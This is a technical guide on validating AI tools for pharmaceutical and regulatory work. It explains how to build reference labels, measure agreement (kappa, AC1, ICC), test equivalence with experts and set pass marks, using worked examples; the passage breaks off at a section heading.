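Another problem with using models to write the reference answers for a test of models is that models may share habits that people don't, and the test will then favour those habits. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels agreed better with GPT-4's (0.62) than with those of unaided humans (0.44). Babaeipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit such biases. In draft Annex 22, PIC/S advises against generating labels with AI and wants a full justification from anyone who does.

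The approach is still worth fixing, because the alternative for very long documents may be a reference full of human omissions. To add the missing blind comparison, two experts could extract 100 randomly chosen items from the protocols by themselves, and a third person could compare their answers with GPT-5's without knowing which were which. This would take a few days of work and directly test the claim of equal accuracy.

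### Resolving differences between experts

Suppose each assessor, working alone, classifies 90% of files correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows how different methods would then perform on 200 files.

| Method | Readings | Correct labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 200 | 90% | Nobody can separate the expert's errors from the tool's |
| Majority of three | 600 | 97% | Two people with the same misconception outvote the one who is right |
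| Two experts, then discussion | 400 and a meeting | Depends on the discussion | The more senior or stubborn person may win |
| Two experts, then a senior arbiter | About 436 | 97% | One person's habits settle all the disputed files |

The arbiter, who reads only the 36 or so files on which the first two experts disagree, does as well as a third full reader with much less work. This is the best default for most teams, as long as the arbiter reads each file before seeing the two earlier judgements. The 97% figure assumes that the assessors' mistakes are unrelated. If they all learned the same wrong rule in training, adding readers won't correct it.

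Discussion is good for finding slips, since someone who overlooked a page will usually admit it when a colleague points to it, but it is less reliable for judgement calls. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade knee X-rays for arthritis independently and then settle their differences in a meeting. Images with identical sets of initial grades sometimes received different final grades, which could be detected only because the team kept the initial grades.

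If a team reports only the consensus, a manager also can't compare the software's error with that of individual experts, and so can't judge whether to use the software. In *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence* (Howard, Stowell and colleagues, 2021), 13 heart specialists each measured 200 ultrasound images twice, without seeing one another's answers or their own earlier ones. The median of their measurements was the reference. The software's measurements of the heart's main chamber scattered around that median with a standard deviation of 3.5 mm, compared with 4.4 mm for the individual experts. The software was therefore closer to the consensus than a typical expert was, even though the experts' own measurements had helped to set the consensus.

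As Howard and colleagues point out, when a tool disagrees with a single expert, the cause may be an error by the tool, a bias in the expert or an ambiguous image. Collecting many blind opinions helps to tell these apart. In the sorting example, the tool missed six high-risk files. If both assessors immediately marked all six as high risk, the tool is failing on easy cases. If they initially split on five of the six, the tool is mostly missing files that people also find hard, and the remedy may be to send such files to a second assessor. The consensus labels are the same in both cases, so the initial judgements are needed to distinguish them. Those judgements also provide the baseline for a pass mark based on the current process.

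### When the criterion itself is unclear

Some disagreements between assessors come from unclear rules rather than mistakes. Suppose the sorting rules make every application from a "new manufacturer" high risk, and a familiar factory has just changed owners. Two assessors could read the same page correctly and still disagree about whether the manufacturer is new. Settling the disagreement by vote would hide the fact that the agency hasn't defined "new".

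The X-ray study illustrates how much can depend on this. Baltay and colleagues took 50 images from a public collection, half with arthritis and half without according to its labels. They left out every image that the collection graded as doubtful. Their own panel nevertheless judged 23 of the 50 doubtful. The same software, giving the same answers, then had several possible scores:

| How the test treats the 23 doubtful images | Software's accuracy |
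|---|---|
| Uses the collection's original labels | 70% of 50 |
| Leaves them out | 78% of 27 |
| Counts them as healthy | 70% of 50 |
| Counts them as arthritis | 60% of 50 |

A program that always answered "arthritis" would also have scored 78%, because 21 of the 27 clear images showed arthritis.

The choice of reference also changed how much the software appeared to help its users, 51 high-school students. Against the original labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when they used the software. Against the panel's labels on the 27 clear images, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful images. The software had learned from the same collection's labels, so on images with no clear answer it moved the students towards the collection's conventions, which counted as improvement. An agency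 that trains a tool on its own past decisions and tests it on more of them also risks mistaking agreement with its conventions for accuracy. The panel's labels aren't definitive either, since its members agreed poorly before they met and graded more severely overall than the collection.

When disagreements cluster around one criterion, the team should stop labelling and take the question to whoever is responsible for the decision the tool supports. That person rewrites the criterion and adds worked examples from outside the test set. The experts then relabel every case the change affects, blind again, including those they had agreed on, because they may have misapplied the old criterion in the same way. If the file lacks the necessary information, "cannot tell" is the correct label, and the tool may be right to answer "undecided". Cases that stay unclear should remain in the test set as a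 separate group, and the team should report the score with them counted each way. If the tool passes under one treatment and fails under another, the agency has to settle the criterion before deciding whether to use the tool.

### Freezing the labels

Once the labels are final, the team stores a dated, read-only copy and runs the tool. The team will almost certainly find some wrong labels afterwards, because people look hard at cases where the tool and the experts differ. Correcting only those cases biases the result. In the sorting example, the tool disagrees with the reference on 22 of 200 files. If the experts re-read these 22 and decide that the tool was right on five, its accuracy rises from 89% to 91.5%. But nobody has re-read the other 178 files, where the tool may have made the same mistakes as the experts. Correcting four such labels would lower the accuracy to 89.5%.

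In a fair recheck, the team mixes the disputed files with a random sample of undisputed ones and gives them to experts who don't know which is which. The team then uses the sample to estimate the errors among all the undisputed files, and reports the scores before and after correction. If the test set is small, the team can have every file re-read. Baltay and colleagues did this after noticing a suspicious pattern in the collection's labels. Their panel graded all 50 images afresh, plus 10 others chosen to include more doubtful cases, so that the readers wouldn't expect every knee to be clearly healthy or clearly diseased.

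## Choosing measures of accuracy and agreement

Once the tool has run, the team compares the tool's answers with the frozen labels. The same answers can score 0.44 or 0.88 depending on the formula, so the team has to choose the formula in advance, as it does the pass mark. PIC/S proposes in draft Annex 22 that a test plan specify the measures and how to calculate them, and that the manufacturer approve the plan before testing.

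### Measures against a reference standard

In the sorting example, the 34 correct flags are true positives (TP), the six misses are false negatives (FN), the 16 false alarms are false positives (FP) and the other 144 files are true negatives (TN). The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Sorting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all cases | How often is the tool right? | 89% |
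| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | What share of high-risk files does it flag? | 85% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | What share of low-risk files does it leave alone? | 90% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | How often is a flag right? | 68% |
| Negative predictive value | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | How often is "low risk" right? | 96% |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | How well does it balance missed files against false flags? | 0.76 |

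An assessor who sees only the tool's answer needs the predictive values, which measure how likely that answer is to be correct. These values depend heavily on how common high-risk files are. The next table keeps sensitivity at 85% and specificity at 90% and changes only the proportion of high-risk files among 2,000 files.

| High-risk files | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
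|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (20%) | 340 | 160 | 60 | 89% | 68% | 96.0% |
| 100 (5%) | 85 | 190 | 15 | 90% | 31% | 99.1% |
| 20 (1%) | 17 | 198 | 3 | 90% | 8% | 99.8% |

In the last row, accuracy hardly changes, but 198 of 215 flags are false, and assessors who notice this may stop taking flags seriously. The negative predictive value is 99.8%, only slightly higher than the 99.0% that a tool would reach by flagging nothing. A team that tested on an enriched sample therefore has to reweight its results to match the mix of cases seen in practice before it reports a predictive value.

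Suppliers often quote the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen high-risk case above a randomly chosen low-risk one. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) simulated software that detects seizures in newborn babies' brain recordings with 90% sensitivity and specificity. When they reduced seizures from half of the recording to one part in 51, false alarms rose from less than one per correct detection to more than five, but the AUC stayed at 0.9.

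The Matthews correlation coefficient did fall in that simulation. It uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the sorting tool, it is 0.69 when 20% of files are high risk and 0.24 when 1% are, so it is useful for comparing versions of a tool on the same cases. However, it can't replace the separate rates, because swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms leaves it unchanged. In its questions about AI systems, the Danish Medicines Agency asks for the four counts. A reader can use them to calculate every measure above except the AUC, which also requires the tool's score for each case.

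### Kappa and its paradox

When two assessors classify the same files and neither is the reference, the simplest measure is the share of files on which they agree. But two people who call nearly everything "low risk" will agree most of the time even if they barely read the files. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that their habits alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

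Suppose two assessors classify two sets of 100 applications.

| | Both say "low" | Only the first says "high" | Only the second says "high" | Both say "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Lopsided set | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the lopsided set, the calculation goes like this:

1. The assessors agree on 85 + 5 = 90 files, so observed agreement is 0.90.
2. Each says "low" 90 times and "high" 10 times. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say "low" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of files and "high" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is 0.82.
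3. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

In the balanced set, chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Raw agreement is 90% in both sets, but kappa is nearly halved in the unbalanced one. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, that changes only the second step. Chance agreement becomes 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "high" answers. With two categories, it cannot exceed 0.5. The balanced set still scores 0.80. In the lopsided set, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72 ÷ 0.82 = 0.88.

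Researchers disagree about whether to trust Cohen's kappa or Gwet's AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-authored, compares the two on diagnoses of personality disorders. For one disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, yet the lowest kappa was 0.565, compared with 0.757 for AC1. The paper favors AC1 because it stays in line with raw agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, which would cover most sorting tasks in drug regulation.

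That advice is risky when the rare answer is the one that matters. Suppose an assessor calls 10 of 100 files high risk and a broken tool calls none high risk. They agree on 90 files. Kappa is 0, which seems right for a tool that gives every file the same answer. AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than the two assessors' AC1 in the lopsided set.

Kljajic and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They simulated groups of accurate and inaccurate raters and measured how well different tests distinguished them. With balanced classes, a test based on kappa and the same test based on AC1 both had a weighted accuracy of 0.99. When one class outnumbered the other 25 to 1, the kappa version scored 0.96 to 0.99 and the AC1 version 0.80 to 0.85.

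Kappa is the better default for safety work. Its low value in the lopsided set is a fair warning, because the assessors agreed on only five of the 15 files that at least one of them called high risk. Its drawback is that it depends on the mix of cases. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, kappa tends to be higher when raters use all the categories about equally often, so a kappa from a site with many serious incidents isn't comparable with one from a site with few.

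Agreement is easier to interpret when it is calculated separately for each answer. For "high", it is twice the number of files that both call high, divided by the total number of "high" answers, or 10 ÷ 20 = 50%. For "low", it is 170 ÷ 180 = 94%. Kappa is low because agreement on "high" is weak, which these percentages show without an estimate of chance agreement.

### Ordered grades and numerical scores

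Kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is wasteful when the answers have an order. *Beyond kappa* (1999) traces the standard remedy, weighted kappa, to a 1968 paper by Cohen. Each disagreement gets a penalty that grows with its distance, and

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Evaluators often square the distance between grades, so that a one-grade error counts as 1 and a two-grade error as 4. Suppose two tools grade 100 production incidents that an expert has graded. The expert and both tools each call 40 incidents low, 20 medium and 40 high.

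| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the expert | 80 | 80 |
| One grade away | 20 | 0 |
| Two grades away | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.50 |

By chance, 32% of pairs would differ by one grade and 32% by two, an average penalty of 0.32 × 1 + 0.32 × 4 = 1.6. Tool A's average penalty is 0.2, giving 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.88, and tool B's is 0.8, giving 0.50. With simple distances instead of squared ones, the results would be 0.79 and 0.58, so the test plan should also specify the weights. The usual weights penalise rating a high-risk incident as low exactly as much as rating a low-risk incident as high, which few quality managers would accept.

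For measurements and numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between raters + remaining error)

This version of the ICC penalises constant offsets. If a tool measured every heart as exactly 5 mm wider than the experts did, its ordinary correlation with their measurements would be perfect, but its ICC would be lower.

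Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of cases. In the heart ultrasound study by Howard and colleagues, the software's ICC against the expert consensus was 0.926 for the width of the main chamber but only 0.535 for the thickness of its rear wall. Yet the standard deviation of its errors was smaller for wall thickness, at 1.4 mm, than for chamber width, at 3.5 mm. The standard deviation between patients is about 6 to 7 mm for chamber width but only 1.6 mm for wall thickness, so even a small error in thickness hides most of the real differences. A team should therefore also report errors in the original units, which a doctor can compare with the difference that would change a treatment.

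### Why "substantial" is no safety standard

Many studies use verbal labels to interpret kappa values. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), for example, cites "established thresholds" under which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial agreement". The statisticians Landis and Koch introduced those thresholds in 1977. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* presents the original scale alongside Altman's 1991 version, which calls the same range "good". Neither scale links its cut-offs to the consequences of a rater's error.

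Against the reference standard, the sorting tool has an observed agreement of 0.89, a chance agreement of 0.65 and a kappa of 0.69, which counts as "substantial" agreement. It misses six of 40 high-risk files and raises 16 false alarms. A tool with those two error counts reversed would miss 16 of 50 high-risk files and raise six false alarms. Its kappa would also be 0.69, but its sensitivity would be 68% instead of 85%. An agency that accepted any kappa above 0.6 would accept both tools.

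Two recent guides, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* and *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, advise against using such labels because the level of agreement needed depends on the use, people apply the scale to coefficients it wasn't made for, and a label hides statistical uncertainty. The choice of coefficient can change the label. The personality-disorder ratings, for example, are "moderate" by their kappa of 0.565 but "substantial" by their AC1 of 0.757, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the labels don't carry over to AC1. A single label would also hide the uncertainty in the sorting tool's kappa, which has a rough 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.81, or from "moderate" to the edge of "almost perfect".

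### Agreement between experts as the yardstick

It is more useful to compare the tool's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Demanding a kappa of 0.80 from a tool makes little sense if two assessors reach 0.53 on the same difficult task. But if they reach 0.90, a tool at 0.69 is clearly worse than a colleague.

The comparison has to be like for like. Suppose every assessor is right on 90% of high-risk files and 90% of low-risk ones, their mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the tool's, and the reference standard is correct. With 20% of files high risk, the expected kappas are:

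| | Against one assessor | Against the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Another assessor | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Sorting tool | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Within each column, the tool does slightly worse than an assessor. But a supplier might claim that the tool beats the experts by comparing its score against the reference (0.69) with the assessors' score against each other (0.53). That comparison is unfair, because an individual assessor makes errors that a good consensus removes.

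Something like this happened with a published seizure detector that Kljajic and colleagues examined. An earlier study, using a different criterion, had reported that the detector was non-inferior to experts. The detector passed a test that compares its agreement with the majority against the experts' agreement with each other, but failed a test in which it replaced each expert in the panel in turn. These replacements lowered the panel's kappa on average, and the lower limit for the change was −0.176, well below the test's threshold of −0.077.

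Statisticians call the like-for-like version individual equivalence, or interchangeability. Its basic quantity is

gap = share of cases on which two experts agree − share on which the tool and an expert agree

In the sorting example, the gap is 82.0% − 81.2% = 0.8 percentage points. The tool qualifies if the upper end of the gap's confidence interval is below a margin that the team fixed in advance. Without a margin, the team can say at most that it found no clear difference, and a small study of a mediocre tool would find the same. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) had no outside margin to use, so it does not treat intervals that include zero as evidence of equivalence.

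A common variant replaces one expert with the tool and recalculates the whole panel's agreement. *SIFTING* (2026) does this for a language model that reads the stage of lung tumours from clinical reports, using 5,000 random resamples and a margin of 0.5%. How strict such a margin is depends on the size of the panel. Suppose the tool agrees with the other experts 3 percentage points less often than the replaced expert did. In a panel of three, the tool is in two of the three pairs, so average agreement falls by 2 points. In a panel of eight, like the one in the radiology study, it is in seven of the 28 pairs, so the average falls by 0.75 points.

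The rule for deciding whether a tool passes also matters. In simulations by Kljajic and colleagues, the best rule averaged the change in kappa over all the replacements. Requiring the tool to match any one rater was useless, because nearly everyone passed, including inaccurate raters. Requiring it to match every rater rejected too many good raters.

### The alternative annotator test, worked through

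In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test for comparing an AI tool with human experts. The test leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the tool or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. They recommend using at least three experts and say that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

Suppose assessors A, B and C and the sorting tool all classify the same 100 applications. The test first leaves out A. On six applications, the tool matched both B and C while A matched neither, so the tool did better. On ten, A matched both and the tool matched neither, so A did better. The other 84 are ties.

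1. The tool did at least as well as A on 84 + 6 = 90 files, a share of 0.90. A did at least as well as the tool on 94, a share of 0.94.
2. The difference in A's favour is 0.04.
3. The test allows a margin, written ε, because the tool is cheaper than a person. The recommended value for experts is 0.2.
4. Scoring each file +1 where A did better, −1 where the tool did better and 0 for a tie gives a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40 ÷ √100 = 0.04.
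5. The test statistic is t = (0.04 − 0.20) ÷ 0.04 = −4.0. A value this low would be very unlikely if the true difference were 0.2 or more, so the tool "wins" against A.
6. Leaving out B, the tool did better on four files, and leaving out C, on two. The ten unanimous files count against it each time. The statistics are −3.8 and −3.5, and both are still wins after a correction for making three comparisons.
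7. The winning rate is 3 out of 3. The tool needs at least half, so it passes.

But this tool contradicted a unanimous panel on one file in ten and did worse than every assessor. It won only because of the margin, and with ε at 0.1 it would not win against any assessor. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin for experts than for casual online workers, partly because experts' time costs more. That is sensible for labelling research data, but in drug regulation, experts' time is often expensive because their mistakes have serious consequences. The procedure allows any margin that a team can justify, so an agency should set one that takes the consequences of errors into account.

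The basic test also fails when one answer dominates. Suppose the three assessors agree on every file and call ten of the 100 high risk. A tool that never flags anything differs from them on those ten files, for a difference of 0.10, and passes with ε at 0.2. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in their own data. Human raters had given 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and the only language model to pass also gave the top score most of the time. They correct for this by weighting each file by the inverse of how common its majority answer is. The ten high-risk files then carry as much weight as the other 90, the difference rises to 0.50, and the tool fails. This weighted version should be the standard for sorting tasks.

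The original test needs the same experts to label all the cases, which is hard to arrange when each assessor has time for only a few long files. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It draws three expert labels for each case, replaces one with the tool's, and tests whether agreement falls by more than a margin. By default, the margin is 10% of the experts' disagreement. If their agreement coefficient is 0.70, the loss must be smaller than 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The formula also adjusts the margin for the size of the panel.

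In simulations with 100 cases, the test passed 88% of tools that were more accurate than the experts and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues also tried it on photographs with known correct labels. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Across 20 real datasets, models given a standard prompt passed 35% of the time.

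This margin widens as experts disagree more, which makes the test easier to pass. When agreement was below 0.1, even random answers sometimes passed, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. That minimum excludes the worst cases, but an agency should want much higher agreement. If its assessors agree at 0.3, it should revise the criterion before it tests any tool against them.

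### When the experts share an error

No comparison with experts can reveal errors that all the experts share. Suppose an agency taught all its assessors that applications from a certain factory are low risk, but the factory has been falsifying its stability data. The assessors would agree with each other, and a tool trained on their decisions would have excellent scores on every agreement measure. A tool that detected the falsified data would score worse. The breast-cancer study rightly describes its result as agreement and "not a claim that either party is biologically correct".

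The remedy is to check at least some answers against facts that don't depend on expert opinion. PIC/S accepts validated equipment or laboratory tests for verifying the labels on test data. A factory can weigh the contents of vials that a camera has passed. An agency can compare old risk ratings with later inspection findings, laboratory tests of the marketed product, or recalls.

Inspection findings usually come from a biased selection of cases, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. Suppose a tool flags 500 of 2,000 applications. Inspectors visit the factories behind all 500 and find serious problems in 340 cases. They also check a random 150 of the 1,500 unflagged applications and find serious problems in six. Among the checked cases alone, sensitivity is 340 ÷ 346, or 98%. But inspectors checked only one in ten unflagged applications, so the six represent about 60, and the tool's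 sensitivity across all applications is about 340 ÷ 400, or 85%. If inspectors had visited no unflagged factories, the team couldn't have estimated sensitivity.

A clean inspection three years after a high-risk rating doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since the rating may have prompted a close review that fixed the problem. The most useful facts for checking a rating are therefore those it couldn't have changed, such as the state of a factory on the day the application arrived. Even 30 or 40 such cases can reveal an error that assessors share, which adding more assessors wouldn't reveal.

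### A minimum set to report

No single coefficient covers all this, but a report can be short. For the sorting tool, with invented details, it might look like this:

| What to report | Sorting tool |
|---|---|
| Full table of counts | 34 correct flags, 6 misses, 16 false alarms, 144 correctly unflagged; 20% of files high risk, as in normal work |
| Results by subgroup | Flagged 27 of 30 high-risk tablet applications and 7 of 10 for capsules |
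| 95% confidence intervals | Sensitivity 71% to 93%; specificity 84% to 94% |
| Agreement between experts, and between tool and expert | Two assessors agree on 82% of files (kappa 0.53); tool and assessor on 81% (kappa 0.51) |
| Errors by severity | Of the 6 misses, 2 had unreliable studies comparing the generic with the original, and 4 had incomplete stability data |

Calderon and colleagues would also report who the experts were, how they were trained, what guidelines they followed and why the team chose its margin. If some cases can be checked against outside facts, the results for those cases are worth reporting in a separate row.

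The last row takes the most work because someone has to read every missed application and judge what the error would have led to. Two tools with identical counts may differ in how serious their misses are. If all six applications a tool missed lacked a routine stability report, the tool might be acceptable with a simple extra check for that document, while a tool that twice accepted an unreliable comparison study may need redesigning. In the subgroup row, the tool missed three of ten high-risk capsule applications, but ten are too few to tell whether it has a real problem with capsules.

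## Setting the pass mark and the number of test cases

A pass mark, or acceptance criterion, is the level of performance a tool must reach before anyone may use it. Many people choose 90%, but how demanding that is depends on the job. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trial participants would have the dangerous reaction to Drug A. A model with 90% sensitivity would miss five of them, who would then be sent home. A camera that catches 90% of defective vials would do worse than inspectors who catch 92%. But a tool that suggests codes to a clerk who checks every one anyway might save a lot of typing at 80% accuracy.

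A pass mark also means little without a stated measure. The 90% threshold in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2026) applies to the accuracy of a tool that sorts applications in South Africa. The 85% benchmark described in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* applies to the repeatability of a tool that scores liver biopsies, so the two figures can't be compared.

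A team can base its pass mark on how well the current process performs, the loss it would tolerate, the relative seriousness of each kind of error, or the cases it most needs to get right. Most uses need more than one of these.

### The performance of the present process

The "no decrease" rule in clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22, under which a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, builds on an older rule. As Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025) notes, the 2011 rules on computer systems already said that replacing a manual process must not lower product quality. Clause 2.8 in the draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* keeps that rule and also forbids any increase in the overall risk of the process. (Annex 22 cites clause 2.7 instead, which in the current draft is about security.)

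Two processes with the same error rate can carry different overall risks because their errors are distributed differently. Inspectors who miss eight defective vials in 100 will probably miss different kinds on different days. A camera with the same rate may miss one kind of crack every time, letting through a whole batch with that crack.

Clause 4.3 depends on a measured baseline. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) says most organisations don't have one. Drapeau cites no survey, but the claim is plausible because a factory's archive shows which risk class each incident received and rarely shows whether that class was right.

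To measure how well inspectors find physical defects, staff mix vials with known defects into normal production and count how many the inspectors catch. For judgements, the team can look up the decisions that staff made on the test cases in their ordinary work and compare them with the reference standard. This is better than using the scores of the experts who labelled the test set, because people may do better when they are being careful for a test than they do in routine work.

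The baseline has its own margin of error. If inspectors caught 92 of 100 defective vials, the exact 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 85% to 96%. If they caught 920 of 1,000, it narrows to about 90% to 94%. A manufacturer that tests its inspectors on only 100 vials could therefore set the pass mark several points too low or too high.

A measured baseline can also show that a tool with a seemingly mediocre score performs about as well as experts. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, software that grades liver biopsies agreed with an expert consensus on 82% of scores for disease activity, compared with 81% for the average pathologist. For fibrosis, or scarring, the figures were 97% and 96%. A fixed pass mark of 90% would have failed both the software and the average pathologist on disease activity.

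ISPE objects that AI may change a process so much that nobody can compare the old and new versions directly. This happens, for example, when people used to measure 20 vials per batch and a camera now checks all 10,000, because the two detection rates are for different tasks. The manufacturer can usually still compare outcomes, such as the number of defective vials per million that leave the factory. Clause 2.8 also supports comparing outcomes, since it concerns the risk of the whole process.

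Matching the present process is only a minimum. If assessors currently miss four in ten high-risk applications, a tool that also misses four in ten meets that minimum but leaves the agency with a serious problem.

### A tolerable loss

The working group behind the CIOMS report discussed acceptable performance at an early meeting. CIOMS (2022) recorded comparison with people as "perhaps the most obvious option", but the group also raised the case of algorithms that perform worse than people. An agency might reasonably accept a tool that performs slightly worse than people if it frees assessors for more important work.

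A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that the team agrees in advance to tolerate. The new process passes if the upper confidence limit for the loss is below the margin. Suppose an assessor and the sorting tool both classify the same 300 high-risk files:

| | Tool flags the file | Tool misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor flags the file | 246 | 24 | 270 |
| Assessor misses it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
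| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

1. The assessor's sensitivity is 270 ÷ 300 = 90% and the tool's is 264 ÷ 300 = 88%, so the observed loss is 2 points.
2. Only the 24 + 18 = 42 files on which they differ affect the comparison. The standard error of the loss is √(42 − 6² ÷ 300) ÷ 300, or about 2.2 points.
3. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 2.16 = 5.5 points.

The tool passes with a margin of 6 points and fails with a margin of 5, so a team that picks the margin after seeing these figures is choosing the result. Converting the margin into a number of applications helps to justify it. If the agency receives 400 high-risk applications a year, a margin of 5 points means accepting up to 20 more misses a year, and someone with authority over the process should be willing to take responsibility for them.

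Read literally, clause 4.3 allows no margin. If a tool and the manufacturer's inspectors are equally good, a test at 95% confidence will show that the tool is at least as good only about one time in 20. The manufacturer would need a tool that is clearly better than its inspectors, or would have to compare raw scores without accounting for chance. ISPE wants the wording to be "equivalent or higher", which would leave room for a margin, but it doesn't propose a size for one.

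Companies testing drugs for MASH, a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation, rely on pathologists to score biopsies, and pathologists often disagree. In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, experts using the AI tool AIM-MASH were more accurate than unassisted experts at scoring inflammation and ballooning (swelling of liver cells), and non-inferior at scoring fat and scarring.

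How much such a result means depends on the comparator. PathAI's *More signal less noise*, the developer's own account, compares the assisted workflow with a single unassisted pathologist and with the median of three unassisted readings. The median is harder to match because it discards one reader's odd score. The assisted workflow was non-inferior in both comparisons. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* describes the system as an aid to one central pathologist, who accepts or rejects each score. The result therefore applies to a pathologist using the software and can't justify using the software alone.

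Margins can also add up. If a factory replaces its inspectors with a camera that is 3 points worse, then replaces the camera twice with the same loss each time, detection falls from 92% to 83% even though each change was within the allowed margin. Each replacement should therefore be compared with the original baseline.

### The cost of a miss and a false alarm

Accuracy counts a missed high-risk file and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose the agency decides that one miss does as much damage as ten false alarms. The sorting tool has a cut-off that determines how readily it flags a file, and changing it gives different results on the same 200 applications:

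| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost (10 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags only clear cases | 12 | 4 | 92% | 124 |
| Tool at its present setting | 6 | 16 | 89% | 76 |
| Tool flags anything doubtful | 2 | 40 | 79% | 60 |
| Unaided assessor | 4 | 16 | 90% | 56 |

Of the three settings, the more accurate ones cost more. With a pass mark of 90% accuracy, the agency would have chosen the setting that misses 12 of 40 high-risk files.

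The last row provides a pass mark. The tool does no more damage than an assessor if its weighted error total is 56 or less per 200 files. It can meet this with 16 false alarms and four misses, a sensitivity of 90%. With 36 false alarms it is allowed only two misses (95%), and with six it is allowed five (87.5%). None of the three settings passes, although the most cautious one comes close.

Choosing between settings often doesn't require knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Moving from the present setting to the cautious one prevents four misses but adds 24 false alarms, or six for each miss prevented. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the cautious setting, whether their own figure is eight or 50. The person responsible for the decision can usually say how many unnecessary full assessments they would accept to avoid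 one light review of a high-risk file.

The calculation has to use the mix of cases expected in practice. If half the files in the test set were high risk, misses would dominate the total, and the agency would choose a more cautious setting than its normal workload justifies. The calculation also works badly when an error can kill. For Drug A, it would be hard to defend any figure for how many nights in hospital equal one death, and a minimum sensitivity is easier to explain and check.

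### Floors for sensitivity and for subgroups

A floor is a minimum score that good results on other measures can't offset. Without one, a tool that raises very few false alarms can pass overall even if it misses more high-risk files than intended. A floor for sensitivity prevents this, but it needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, since a tool that flags every file has perfect sensitivity.

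Subgroups need floors for a similar reason. Suppose a test includes 300 high-risk applications, 240 for tablets and 60 for capsules:

| | High-risk files | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Capsules | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| All | 300 | 267 | 89% |

The tool clears an overall mark of 85% even though it misses more than a third of the high-risk capsules. The classifier that underrated incidents at a packaging site could have passed the same way if most of the test incidents had come from the sterile site. Clause 4.2 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22 allows different criteria for different subgroups and makes an expert in the process responsible for them. A manufacturer could require at least 99% for cracks that let bacteria into a vial and at least 80% for scratches on the glass.

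Each floor for a group requires enough test cases from that group, and each added floor makes a good tool more likely to fail by chance. If a tool has a 90% chance of meeting each of five floors, and the results are independent, it has a 59% chance of meeting all five. A team should therefore set floors only for the few groups where failure would do the most harm, and report results for the other groups without a pass mark.

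### Why a score of 90% may not demonstrate 90%

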